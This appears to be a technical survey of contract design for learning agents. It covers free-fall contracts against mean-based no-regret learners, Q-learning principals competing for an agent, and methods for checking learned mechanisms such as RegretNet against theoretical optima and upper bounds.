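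Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, meaning it rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Formally, if an action trails another by more than $\gamma T$ in a game of $T$ rounds, the agent chooses it with probability at most $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

### How a falling share works

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, work out how a principal should pay a mean-based agent over many rounds. In their main example, success is worth 1 to the principal and the agent has three actions:

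| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Medium effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 1/2 | 1 |

If the agent's share of the reward stays fixed, the principal must offer 1/3 to induce medium effort and 2/3 to induce high effort. Either share leaves the principal with 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose the principal instead pays very slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and then nothing for the other 600. The agent compares what each action would have earned in total:

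| After round | Idle | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

While the pay lasts, medium and high effort both earn 1/6 per round, and the tiny extra payment tips the agent towards high effort. Once the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6, so the agent drops to medium effort almost at once. Medium effort still has a lead of 100 over idling, which takes 600 unpaid rounds to use up. The principal earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, a total of 500, which is a quarter more than the best fixed contract would give it.

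The agent earns 100 and then loses 100. No single action would have earned it more over the whole period, so it has no regret, even though it worked without pay for 600 rounds. High effort followed by idling would have earned it 100, but regret is measured only against actions repeated in every round.

### Why the share should drop straight to zero

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that it is the best the principal can do with linear contracts. If action $i$ costs $c_i$ and produces an average reward of $R_i$, its total payoff after $t$ rounds is $t(\bar\alpha R_i-c_i)$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average share so far. A mean-based agent therefore acts as if the average share were the current one. The proof takes any sequence of shares and improves it in steps, none of which lowers the principal's profit:

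1. While the agent sticks to one action, replace the changing shares with their average. The agent's behaviour and total pay stay the same.
2. Where the agent is indifferent between two actions, raise the share very slightly so that it takes the more productive one.
3. After these changes, the agent's effort can only fall over time.
4. If the principal still pays something during the fall, shift that pay to an earlier point. The agent then stays at the more productive action for longer, and the average share ends up the same.

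This leaves contracts in which the principal pays one fixed share and then zero. The best free-fall contract starts at a share where the agent is indifferent between two actions, and it ends when the average share over all rounds so far is also a point of indifference. The principal therefore only has to compare pairs of these indifference shares. The fraction of rounds in which the principal pays is the final average divided by the starting share. In the example, this fraction is one half.

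In the work-or-shirk example, free fall gains the principal nothing because the agent would drop straight to shirking, which earns the principal 0.156 per round instead of 0.5. The strategy can work only if there is an intermediate action that is valuable to the principal when she pays nothing for it.

This result also relies on the principal changing only the scale of its payments. Guruganesh and colleagues give an example with four outcomes in which the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round, while a contract that varies the payments separately earns at least 0.764. They do not know whether any algorithm can always find the best contract of the second kind. For general games, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that even a player who knows a mean-based opponent's exact rule cannot efficiently plan a nearly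 optimal sequence of moves, with or without randomisation, unless P = NP.

The principal must also know the agent's costs. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes that a player without this knowledge may need exponentially many rounds to approximate the Stackelberg payoff against a mean-based learner that forgets slowly.

### When both sides gain

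Over the whole period, the agent earns what it would have earned if the principal had paid the average share in every round. The agent therefore gains from free fall when that average is higher than the best fixed share.

Suppose low effort costs 0.02 and succeeds 30 percent of the time, medium effort costs 0.27 and succeeds 70 percent of the time, and high effort costs 0.495 and always succeeds. The best fixed share is 1/15, which buys low effort. The principal makes 0.28 per round and the agent makes nothing. The best free-fall contract pays a share of 0.75 for 1,000 rounds and nothing for the next 200. The principal then averages 0.325 per round and the agent 0.1675. High effort creates much more value, but with a fixed contract the principal would have to give too much of it to the agent. With the free-fall contract, the principal recovers some of that value during the unpaid rounds.

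Guruganesh and colleagues construct cases with $n$ actions in which the principal's payoff rises by a factor proportional to $n$ and the agent's by a factor proportional to $\log n$. The gains persist when the rewards change slightly, but the proof does not show how common such cases are.

A more sophisticated agent would avoid the unpaid work. Swap regret measures what an agent could have gained by replacing one action with another in just the rounds where it used the first. In the example with three actions, idling instead of making medium effort would have saved the agent 100, so its swap regret is 1/12 per round. If an agent's swap regret vanishes, no contract that changes over time earns the principal more than the best fixed one. Hartline describes a way to convert any no-regret algorithm into one whose swap regret vanishes. But in the example where both sides gain, the agent would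 lose its 0.1675 per round if its algorithm were converted.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends this result to all such problems in which the agent has no private information. If the agent's swap regret averages $\delta$ per round, the principal can exceed its optimal payoff by at most order $\delta$, but may fall short of it by order $\sqrt\delta$. The shortfall can be larger because the agent can make occasional large mistakes and still have a small average regret. An agent that gives up 0.1 in one round out of ten loses an average of 0.01 per round, but each of those mistakes may cost the principal its whole profit for the round.

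With private information, even low swap regret may not protect the agent. In repeated auctions with a mean-based bidder, the seller can take the entire surplus, but the auction needed to do this is too strange to be practical.

### When the principal does not know the end date

Whether a free-fall contract benefits the principal depends on when the relationship ends. In the example with three actions, the agent stops working after round 1,200 and the principal's total stays at 500. A fixed contract would have earned the same total by round 1,500 and more after that. If the relationship had ended at round 600, the principal would have gained nothing from its plan.

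Starting again is expensive because each stretch of unpaid work lowers the average share, and the principal has to pay more than that average to raise it. Raising it takes longer each time because there is more history to outweigh.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the end date limits the principal's advantage. For any target, such as earning 5 percent more than the best fixed contract, if the latest possible end date is far enough beyond the earliest, no contract can meet the target at every date in between, even if the principal randomises. Some smaller advantage is always possible, provided that free fall would have helped with a known end date.

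### Q-learning principals that compete for an agent

The free-fall results are theorems about agents that learn, whereas Fu and Qi (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract*, ran experiments in which the principals learn. Two principals each own a project, and one agent divides its effort between the projects. Each unit of effort yields one unit of revenue beyond the initial investment. Each principal takes a share of its own project's revenue, which Fu and Qi call a tax rate, and the agent keeps the rest. A total effort of $e$ costs the agent $e^2$.

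When a single principal takes a share $p$, the agent's best effort is $(1-p)/2$. The principal receives $p(1-p)/2$, which is highest at $p=0.5$. A Q-learning principal found this optimum.

With two principals, the agent puts all its effort into the project with the lower share. Each principal kept a table of 101 possible shares, with no memory of earlier rounds, and made fewer random choices as training went on. The agent did not learn and always gave its best response. When each principal cared only about its own profit, both ended at 0.01, the lowest positive share. This is also the theoretical equilibrium, because at any higher share a principal gains by undercutting its rival.

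Fu and Qi then made the principals share their profits, giving each a fraction $\gamma$ of the joint profit plus a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of its own. At $\gamma=0.5$ they split everything equally, and the lower of their two shares rose to 0.5, as with a single principal. Fu and Qi call this collusion, but they wrote the profit sharing into the rewards, and 0.5 is the best choice for two principals with a common interest. By contrast, the Q-learning sellers that Calvano and co-authors simulated learned to charge high prices even though each kept its own profit.

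The intermediate cases may be a real departure from equilibrium. At $\gamma=0.25$, the principal with the lower share gets three quarters of the joint profit, so undercutting still pays. If the agent divides its effort equally between equal offers, no equilibrium share is above 0.02. Fu and Qi report that the learned share rises gradually with $\gamma$ instead of staying near zero until the profits are almost fully shared. The principals could not have been punishing each other for undercutting, because they had no memory. One possible cause is that each principal formed its early estimates while its rival was choosing at random. With separate profits, the best share against a random rival is 1/3. Profit sharing weakens the incentive to undercut, so estimates from that period may last longer.

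Fu and Qi also lowered the cost of effort on one principal's project. With separate profits, that principal could then keep a share well above zero. This fits the theory, in which it can keep at most about 0.18 when effort costs 20 percent less on its project and 20 percent more on the other. With full profit sharing, they report a share above 0.5. The theoretical optimum is still 0.5, because lower effort costs raise output by the same proportion at every share. The agent in their program chose from a limited list of effort levels, which may explain the difference.

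### What changed in the 2024 version

In a later version under the same title, Qi (2024) gives the two principals a memory of one round and tests 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, with 1,000 runs for each. The pattern is the same, and Qi calls the coordination under profit sharing "spontaneous coupling". Qi writes that the agent now uses Q-learning too, but the printed algorithm still calculates the agent's best effort directly, so neither version, as printed, tests an agent that learns.

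The later version also gives results for a single principal. The table compares those for a principal that remembers four rounds with the theoretical optimum and with shares picked at random.

| | Average share | Average effort | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical optimum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.1250 |
| Q-learning | 0.4994 | 0.2504 | 1.0822 |
| Random shares | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0825 |

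The learned averages for share and effort are close to the theoretical values, but a principal that picked shares at random would come just as close and earn the same profit. This is probably because the averages include the early rounds, when most choices were random.

The share on which the principal settled is better evidence. It fell from 0.520 with a memory of one round to 0.505 with a memory of four. However, Qi reports that the principal settled after 250 to 310 iterations, when it would still have been choosing at random more than 99.8 percent of the time under the stated exploration formula. The reported settling time and the formula cannot both be right unless an iteration means something other than one round.

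### Training errors or correct predictions

Some departures from equilibrium would disappear with more training or a better algorithm, and these can reasonably be called errors. For example, the shares that agents learn in a simulation can depend on when the programmer chooses to stop exploration. An agent that works unpaid for 600 rounds is making an expensive mistake, and its owner has good reason to stop it or replace the algorithm. Likewise, when agents have wrong beliefs, as in the work of Yılmaz and colleagues, the principal's extra profit lasts only until the agents notice. A contract that relies on a flaw in the agent may therefore not work for long.

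Hartline argues for treating such behaviour as a prediction. Sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already use algorithms, many of them supplied by the marketplaces, so a principal dealing with these sellers needs to know what their algorithms will do. Exact equilibrium is a demanding standard because Nash equilibria are hard to compute, whereas simple algorithms can achieve no regret. An agent that always gives its best response also achieves no regret. Guruganesh and colleagues add that people often join a team or a firm without knowing how it will reward them, and have to learn from experience.

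Longer training does not remove free fall either. The principal's advantage stays at a quarter however many rounds there are, as long as the principal knows the number of rounds. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the extra profit per round does vanish over time. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an opponent can still force a total regret of order $\max(1/\eta,\ \eta T)$ over $T$ rounds on a broad class of learners with learning rate $\eta$. This is about $\sqrt T$ at the best learning rate, so no learning rate removes it.

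The predictions depend on the principal knowing the agent's learning rule. Suppose the agent in the example with three actions bases its choices on the last 100 rounds instead of its whole history. After the pay stops under the free-fall contract, the agent works for only about 50 more rounds, and the principal ends with 225 instead of the expected 500. A fixed share would have earned the principal about 400 from either kind of agent.

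Recent research on incentives for learning agents therefore tries to assume less about the algorithm:

- *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* proposes a method in two phases for a principal and an agent that both learn. The principal first estimates which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. The loss in total welfare per round shrinks to zero if the agent explores enough and its regret is low. The principal pays for actions it can observe, so hidden effort is not part of the problem.
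- *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers a principal that both pays agents and sends them signals. If the agents have vanishing swap regret for each signal, the principal cannot do noticeably better than in its best equilibrium.
- *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) trains a professor who recommends students and a recruiter who decides whether to hire them. The professor's recommendations quickly came close to the theoretical optimum. When the professor could also charge the recruiter a share of the reward, the price varied more.

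A principal that does not know how its agent learns can use a fixed contract with a small safety margin. Lin and Chen prove that this earns close to the optimal payoff against any no-regret agent, and the principal needs to know only a bound on the agent's regret. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* shows that a margin that makes the contract robust to a further loss of $\varepsilon$ by the agent lowers the principal's payoff by at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon$.

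## How learned solutions are checked against theory

A safety margin protects the principal only if it covers the mistakes that agents actually make, and those mistakes can go unnoticed during training. The principal's measured profit depends on how the agents behaved in training, so if they responded badly, it may be higher than any contract could earn from agents that respond well.

### A profit above the optimum

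In the effort example, the best contract pays 1 for a good outcome and earns the principal 0.5. Suppose training ends at a payment of 0.99 with an agent that still works. Working earns the agent $0.9 \times 0.99 - 0.8 = 0.091$ and shirking would earn it 0.099, so its deviation gain is 0.008. The principal's measured profit is $1.4 - 0.891 = 0.509$, which is above the true optimum of 0.5. An agent that gives its exact best response would shirk, and profit would fall to 0.057.

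A small deviation gain for the agent does not imply a small loss for the principal. At a payment of $1-x$, an agent that works could gain $0.8x$ by switching to another action. As $x$ shrinks, this gain goes to zero, but the principal still loses about 0.444 if the agent switches. The loss depends on whether some other action is almost as good for the agent and much worse for the principal.

The more contracts a principal compares in search of the best one, the more likely it is to find one where the agents' mistakes happen to raise the measured profit.

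### What each check can reveal

Researchers use six main checks, and each can miss something important.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a formula in a simple case | Faults in the program or the training method | Failures that appear only in harder problems |
| Exact solver on small instances | Profit lost through poor optimisation | Losses that grow with the size of the problem |
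| Qualitative predictions | Effects that go in the wrong direction | Wrong sizes and wrong thresholds |
| New agents under the fixed contract | Profit that depended on the original agents | Mistakes that the new agents repeat |
| Deviation gain | Agents that could clearly do better | Large losses to the principal from tiny gains |
| Upper bound on the payoff | Payoffs too high to be real | Inflated payoffs that stay below the bound |

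A comparison with a formula should cover payoffs as well as the shape of the solution. For example, a payment of 0.99 is within 1 percent of the correct payment but loses 89 percent of the profit. The learned wages matched Mirrlees's formula, but only in shape, while the tax experiment also compared welfare with that under the Saez schedule.

An exact solver gives a stricter test because it shows how far the learned solution falls short of the optimum on each problem, as the linear-program benchmark did for DeLU networks. But success rates can drop quickly as problems grow. In the sales procedure with messages, the share of training runs that ended with an efficient mechanism fell from 100 percent with two types per buyer to zero with five.

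When the full problem has no exact solution, a simpler version may have one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the best result for a seller without messages by hand. Suppose each of two buyers has one of $n$ equally likely values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The seller sets a first price that the lowest $k$ values refuse, and then offers the item to the other buyer for nothing. Welfare falls short of the efficient level by

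$$\frac{\binom{n-k+1}{3}+\binom{k+1}{3}}{n^2(n-1)}.$$

The first term counts sales to the first buyer when the second buyer values the item more, and the other term counts sales to the second buyer when the first values it more. With four values, the best choice is $k=2$ and the shortfall is $2/48$, or about 0.042. A learned mechanism that beats this benchmark shows that messages help, but it may still be far from the best mechanism with messages.

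Qualitative predictions can expose a failure even when no exact solution exists. In the team experiments by Mu and colleagues, profit rose when effort became costly to observe, which was a sign that training had missed the best commitment. But a result that changes in the predicted direction is only weak evidence of a good contract. An agent that wrongly works at 0.99 would still pass a test of whether higher pay leads to more work.

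### New agents under a fixed contract

Researchers can test whether a contract works only with the agents it was trained on by freezing the contract and training new agents from scratch, as Ivanov and colleagues did in the Coin Game. If profit falls, the original result depended on the original agents.

If profit does not fall, the new agents may have made the same mistake. At a payment of 0.99, shirking earns 0.008 more on average, but the payment in any one round varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. An agent would have to try each action about 11,000 times before the difference reached two standard errors. New agents that train for only a few thousand rounds could easily keep working, and the contract would pass the check.

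Training the new agents with a different algorithm reduces this risk, and computing the exact best response removes it. Ivanov and colleagues could compute the exact best response for their random game trees. In the five-round prisoner's dilemma, a principal that remembers only the agent's last move has eight deterministic policies, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the agent until its total payoff was within 0.25 of the best possible against each one. That guarantee covers only agents that also remember a single move.

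Stable behaviour is weaker evidence of equilibrium than a check that each seller is playing a best response. The simulated sellers on the platform stopped learning once their preferred prices had been stable for long enough. The researchers describe this as a stopping rule, not a certificate of equilibrium. For the hand-designed display rule, they also checked all 225 pairs of prices to see whether either seller could profit by changing its own price. At each cost, the only pair that passed was the one towards which the rule steers sellers. This check considers one round at a time, so it does not cover sellers that react to each other's earlier prices.

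### From low regret to an approximate equilibrium

With several agents, a researcher can use regret to measure deviation gains. Suppose the agents play $T$ rounds, and $a^t$ is the combination of actions in round $t$. Let $\sigma$ be the distribution that picks one of these rounds at random and returns its actions. If agent $i$ has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, then for every fixed action $a_i'$,

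$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The left side is what the agent would gain by committing to $a_i'$ before seeing a recommendation drawn from $\sigma$. If the inequality holds for every agent, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in this way, so $\sigma$ is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In 2015, Jason Hartline and co-authors extended the result to agents with independent private types, where the condition must hold for each type separately.

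The result concerns average play, and behaviour in any one round can be far from equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If play cycles through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads, each player wins half the time. Neither would do better by always making the same choice, so both have zero regret, even though the loser of every round would have won it by switching.

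A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include behaviour that a sensible agent would avoid. Under the free-fall contract, the agent worked unpaid for 600 rounds and still had no regret, so its play would pass an exact check for this equilibrium.

### What a certificate of 0.05 promises

In the sales procedure with messages, the buyers stopped adapting once no type could gain more than 0.05 by switching labels, on a scale where the highest value is 1. After each update, the program tested the buyers' current mixed strategies, then the label each type favoured most, then the average of play so far, and accepted the first to pass. It computed the gains over every combination of values and labels, so the test had no sampling error.

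The certificate's guarantee therefore applies only to one mechanism and one response. Other buyers may respond differently, and welfare may differ from the intended level by more than 0.05.

The example with two types per buyer shows how far welfare can fall when responses are within the tolerance. Under the mechanism described earlier, accurate labels give a welfare of 0.44. Suppose instead that buyer 1 always sends H, and buyer 2 sends H whenever its value is high and half the time when it is low. Buyer 1's low type then earns 0.05 but could earn 0.10 by sending L. Its gain would be exactly 0.05, and no other type could gain anything, so the response passes. But the item sometimes goes unsold, and welfare is only 0.40. If the high types also make the mistakes that the tolerance allows, welfare can fall to about 0.37, below the 0.38 that the seller could achieve without messages.

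The reported results already include any such loss, because the researchers calculated welfare from the response the buyers reached. Different buyers with equally small deviation gains might produce less welfare. A designer could test for this by searching for the lowest welfare among all responses that pass the deviation-gain check.

### Upper bounds on the principal's payoff

A researcher can sometimes calculate an upper bound on the best possible payoff without finding the contract that achieves it, and a measured payoff above that bound must be wrong. The dual of the linear program, which gave the revenue bound for auctions, also gives one for contracts.

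In the effort example, let the payments be $t_g$ for a good outcome and $t_b$ for a bad one. The agent works only if $0.8t_g-0.8t_b\ge 0.8$. Multiplying this by a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ and rearranging the expected payment gives

$$0.9t_g+0.1t_b\ \ge\ 0.8\lambda+(0.9-0.8\lambda)\,t_g+(0.1+0.8\lambda)\,t_b .$$

Payments cannot be negative, so the last two terms are at least zero when $\lambda \le 1.125$. Inducing work then costs the principal at least $0.8\lambda$, which leaves a profit of at most $1.4-0.8\lambda$. Letting the agent shirk earns at most 0.156, which is less, so no contract can earn more than $1.4-0.8\lambda$.

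With $\lambda=1.125$, the bound is 0.5, which proves that the measured profit of 0.509 is impossible. With $\lambda=1.1$, the bound is 0.52, which is still valid but too loose to rule out that profit.

Jiang and colleagues report how far RegretNet's revenue was from the optimum in auctions where the optimum is known. These auctions have two bidders and two items, and each bidder values each item at either 3 or some higher amount.

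| Higher value | Best truthful revenue | RegretNet's revenue | Bidders' gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.722 | 6.680 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 7.477 | 7.502 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 9.150 | 9.174 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 12.740 | 12.805 | 0.010 |

In three of the four cases, RegretNet's revenue was higher than any truthful auction could earn, as in the example with a payment of 0.99. In the first case it was below the optimum, although the gain from misreporting was about as large as in the last case. The size of that gain therefore did not show how far the revenue was from the optimum, or whether it was above or below it.

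For one bidder and two items with uniform values, the optimal expected revenue is 0.549. The dual upper bound was 0.558 on a grid with 50 levels per value and 0.552 with 200. For other distributions, a valid bound needs an additional correction, which shrinks as the grid gets finer. Jiang and colleagues say the corrected bound is loose on coarse grids.

Many contract problems also have a cruder upper bound on what the principal can earn. If the agent can always refuse to take part, the principal cannot earn more than the largest total surplus, which is 0.6 in the effort example. Finding that surplus requires solving a problem with only one decision-maker, so it may be feasible even for contracts over many steps.

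### Proving that a learned mechanism is truthful

Testing can find a profitable false report but cannot prove that none exists. RegretNet's gradient search may miss the most profitable false report, so its measured regret can be too low. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), an early response to this problem, used integer programming to certify an upper bound on the regret.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* certifies that a single-item auction is exactly truthful. Myerson showed that this requires a winner to still win after raising its bid, and to pay the lowest bid that would have won. The allocation determines the payment, so the researchers only have to verify the first condition.

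The allocation comes from a small ReLU network, which a mixed-integer program can represent exactly because each unit is either on or off. The program searches all possible bids for a case where a winner would lose by bidding more. If it proves there is none, the auction is truthful for every bid, not just those in a test set. If it finds one, the researchers retrain the network with a penalty on that case. As a last resort, they raise the winner's price until no higher bid could lose.

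For most distributions, retraining from a new starting point was enough. But for two that the researchers designed to be difficult, 100 attempts at each took hundreds of hours in total and still gave much less revenue than the full procedure.

The certificate covers truthfulness but not revenue. The researchers instead compare revenue with an upper bound, which they compute from an allocation that always picks the most profitable bidder, even where this breaks the first condition. In their main comparison, the average gap to this bound was 0.26 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a version of RegretNet that they had made fully truthful. The main limitation is that verification is practical only for very small networks.

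*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) proposes examining a trained auction's internal features to complement such proofs. Its audit changes those features and measures the effect on allocations, payments and incentives. This may help explain a failure, but it does not rule out others.

### Runs, checkpoints and baselines

Even a correct measurement can mislead if it comes from too few training runs. In the platform experiment, one PPO run in five produced a rule worse than a fixed price cap. At that rate, three runs would all succeed about half the time, and ten would all succeed 11 percent of the time. Even 25 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

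The results also vary with the agents, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the training runs and the simulated sellers. PPO fell short of the hand-designed rule by 0.038 on average, with a standard error of 0.017. They chose their statistical tests after seeing the results, so a moderate difference like this one is less convincing than it would be in a planned test. Choosing the tests afterward matters little for the message mechanisms, where all 25 runs beat the benchmark in every setting. If each run were equally likely to land above or below the benchmark, all 25 would land on the same side about once in 17 million times.

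Picking the checkpoint with the highest score introduces another bias. If 50 checkpoints are equally good, but each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.022 too high on average. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the checkpoint with one set of agents and report its score with another. In the platform experiment, the best run was chosen using five pairs of sellers at each cost, and the final scores came from 25 new pairs.

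A good baseline is as important as a careful test. Without the hand-designed rule as a baseline, the comparison with the fixed cap would have made PPO look more useful than it was. The researchers ran random search only once, so its score does not show how much results vary between runs. Another comparison that takes little computation is to start the same local search from the learned solution and from a trivial one, such as paying nothing. If both searches end at about the same profit, the learning contributed little.

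### Errors in solving the model and errors in the model

All of these checks take the model of the agents as given. They can reveal solver error, the difference between the earnings measured in training and what the contract would earn from agents that behave as the model assumes. They do not detect model error, the difference between what the contract would earn from those agents and what it would earn from real ones.

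A principal can eliminate solver error and still do badly if its model of the agent is wrong. Suppose that in the effort example it adds a safety margin and pays 1.025, so that it earns 0.4775 in the model. If the real agent's cost of working is 0.85 instead of 0.8, the agent will work only for at least 1.0625, so it shirks and the principal earns 0.053. An exact solver, a deviation check and an upper bound would not have revealed the problem, because all three would have used the wrong cost.

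Fitting the model to past behaviour may not reveal an agent's cost. An agent with a cost of 0.4 and one with a cost of 0.8 both work for a payment of 1, so records from that contract cannot distinguish them. At a payment of 0.6, only the first would work. The principal has to vary the contract to learn which agent it faces.

In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) study the same ambiguity by trying to infer an unknown payment rule from the actions of agents responding to it. Their method starts with a candidate rule, calculates what each agent would have earned from every other action, and predicts how the agents' choices should change as they learn. It then adjusts the rule until the predictions fit the observed choices.

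Different rules can lead to the same equilibrium, so the method also uses agents' choices before they settle down. Actions still reveal only differences between payoffs, so An and Du test separately whether the inferred rule fits the observed behaviour, matches the true payoff differences, and predicts behaviour in new conditions. A model of the agents needs the same separate tests, because a principal that changes the contract relies on the model's predictions in new conditions. Their experiments use only simulated agents, so they do not show whether the assumed way of learning fits people or commercial software.

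### Tests with people and deployed systems

Some evidence already suggests that the standard model mispredicts how people behave. Mu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Mathias Erlei and Heike Schenk-Mathes in which participants departed markedly from the predicted equilibrium, and they say limited rationality is needed to explain the results.

*The Good Shepherd* and *The AI Economist* tested complete learned rules on people. Such a test shows whether a rule works, but either kind of error could cause a disappointing result. For example, when the learned tax lost its advantage over the Saez tax, the comparison alone could not show which part of the simulated workers' behaviour was unrealistic.

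An experiment could isolate model error by measuring how people respond to different payments. Researchers would randomly assign people to payments, including some just above and just below the predicted threshold, and compare the results with predictions made in advance. In the effort example, if 90 percent of people worked at one payment and 80 percent at another, good outcomes would occur 82 and 74 percent of the time. About 420 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Repeating the task would also show how quickly people adjust, which a principal needs to know if it plans to change the contract.

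Deployed systems can test behaviour at a larger scale. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and co-authors, who found that adopting pricing software was associated with higher margins. This finding fits the simulations in which pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high, but does not show how such software would respond to a new display rule. Security agencies have used Stackelberg models to plan patrols at Los Angeles airport and in wildlife reserves. Records of what offenders did under different patrols could test the responses those models assume.

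A platform could test a display rule in a randomly chosen subset of its markets. It would have to assign whole markets, because sellers in the same market react to one another. It would also have to wait for sellers to adapt, and the simulation may be a poor guide here. At one price change an hour, the 100,000 stable rounds the simulation required would alone take more than 11 years, so a real platform would mostly see sellers that were still learning.
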